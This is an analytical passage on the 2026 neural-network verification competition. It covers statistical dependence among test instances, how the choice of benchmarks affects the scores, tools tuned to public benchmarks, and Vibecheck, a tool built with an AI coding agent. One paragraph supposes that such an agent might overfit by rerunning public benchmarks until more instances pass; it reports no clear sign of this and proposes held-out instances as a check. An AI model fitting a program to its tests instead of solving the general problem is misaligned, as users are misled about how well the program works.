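The test assumes that the instances are independent, but the traffic-sign instances are not. Each image appears at five values of ε, and a counterexample at the smallest ε is also a counterexample at the other four. The 45 instances therefore come from only nine pairs of image and network, and α,β-CROWN's lead of 14 counterexamples could come from as few as three of those pairs. Three wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.25, whereas a lead of 14 across 45 independent instances would be significant however the two tools'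 answers overlapped. The largest item in the overall margin may therefore be weak evidence of which tool is better on binarised networks. Testing 45 different images at a single ε would have provided much stronger evidence for the same running time.

The choice of benchmarks also makes the 65-point lead uncertain. If the 24 benchmarks were a random sample of everything people might want to verify, the lead would have a standard error of about 46 points. α,β-CROWN was ahead on nine benchmarks and behind on two, which gives a p-value of 0.07. It is the more likely of the two tools to win on a new set of benchmarks, but that is far from certain. Its 530-point lead over PyRAT depends less on the choice of benchmarks, since PyRAT did not outscore it on any of them.

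### Tuning to public benchmarks

Teams proposed the 2026 benchmarks between April and June and submitted their tools by mid-July, so every developer could practise on the instances that would later be scored. Many of the benchmarks had been public for much longer. Of the 24 in the regular track, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. The rules also let developers supply their tools' settings. The NNV team writes that it tailors its approach to each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team published a separate competition version, which it advises against using for anything else, but NeuralSAT's developers say their tool ran without tuning.

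The competition therefore measures how well a tool can perform when experts set it up for problems they know. König and colleagues tested how well tools perform for an ordinary user with default settings, and they regard both approaches as valid. A user whose networks differ from the benchmarks would probably learn more from tests with default settings. But these tests can underrate a tool that would have worked after a small change.

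Teams also proposed many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT and SoundnessBench. Vibecheck still scored about two points more than α,β-CROWN on those seven together, but they account for half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT. The α,β-CROWN developers may have proposed harder problems, which would widen the gap between a strong tool and a weaker one, or they may have chosen problems that suit their methods. Either explanation is consistent with the scores.

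Vibecheck makes the question of tuning more pressing. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It uses known techniques, including bound propagation, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also has a solver for the splitting that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years, and it received no penalties in the regular track.

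A coding agent can run a public benchmark repeatedly and revise the program until more instances pass, so a tool built this way might overfit the competition's benchmarks more than other tools do. The results show no clear sign of this. On the four regular benchmarks with 2026 in their names, Vibecheck scored 387 points and α,β-CROWN 383. However, those benchmarks were also public before the deadline, so they are not a real test of overfitting. A real test would use new instances from the same sources, such as those that the script supplied with the Collins aircraft maintenance benchmark can generate from a different random seed. A tool that did much worse on the new instances than on the published ones would be overfitted.

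The organisers list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions but do not yet give a method. They are also considering scored benchmarks that track progress from year to year, which would presumably have to keep the same instances. Developers would then have even longer to tune their tools to those instances, so meeting both goals would require a fixed set for measuring progress and a hidden or newly generated set for ranking the tools.
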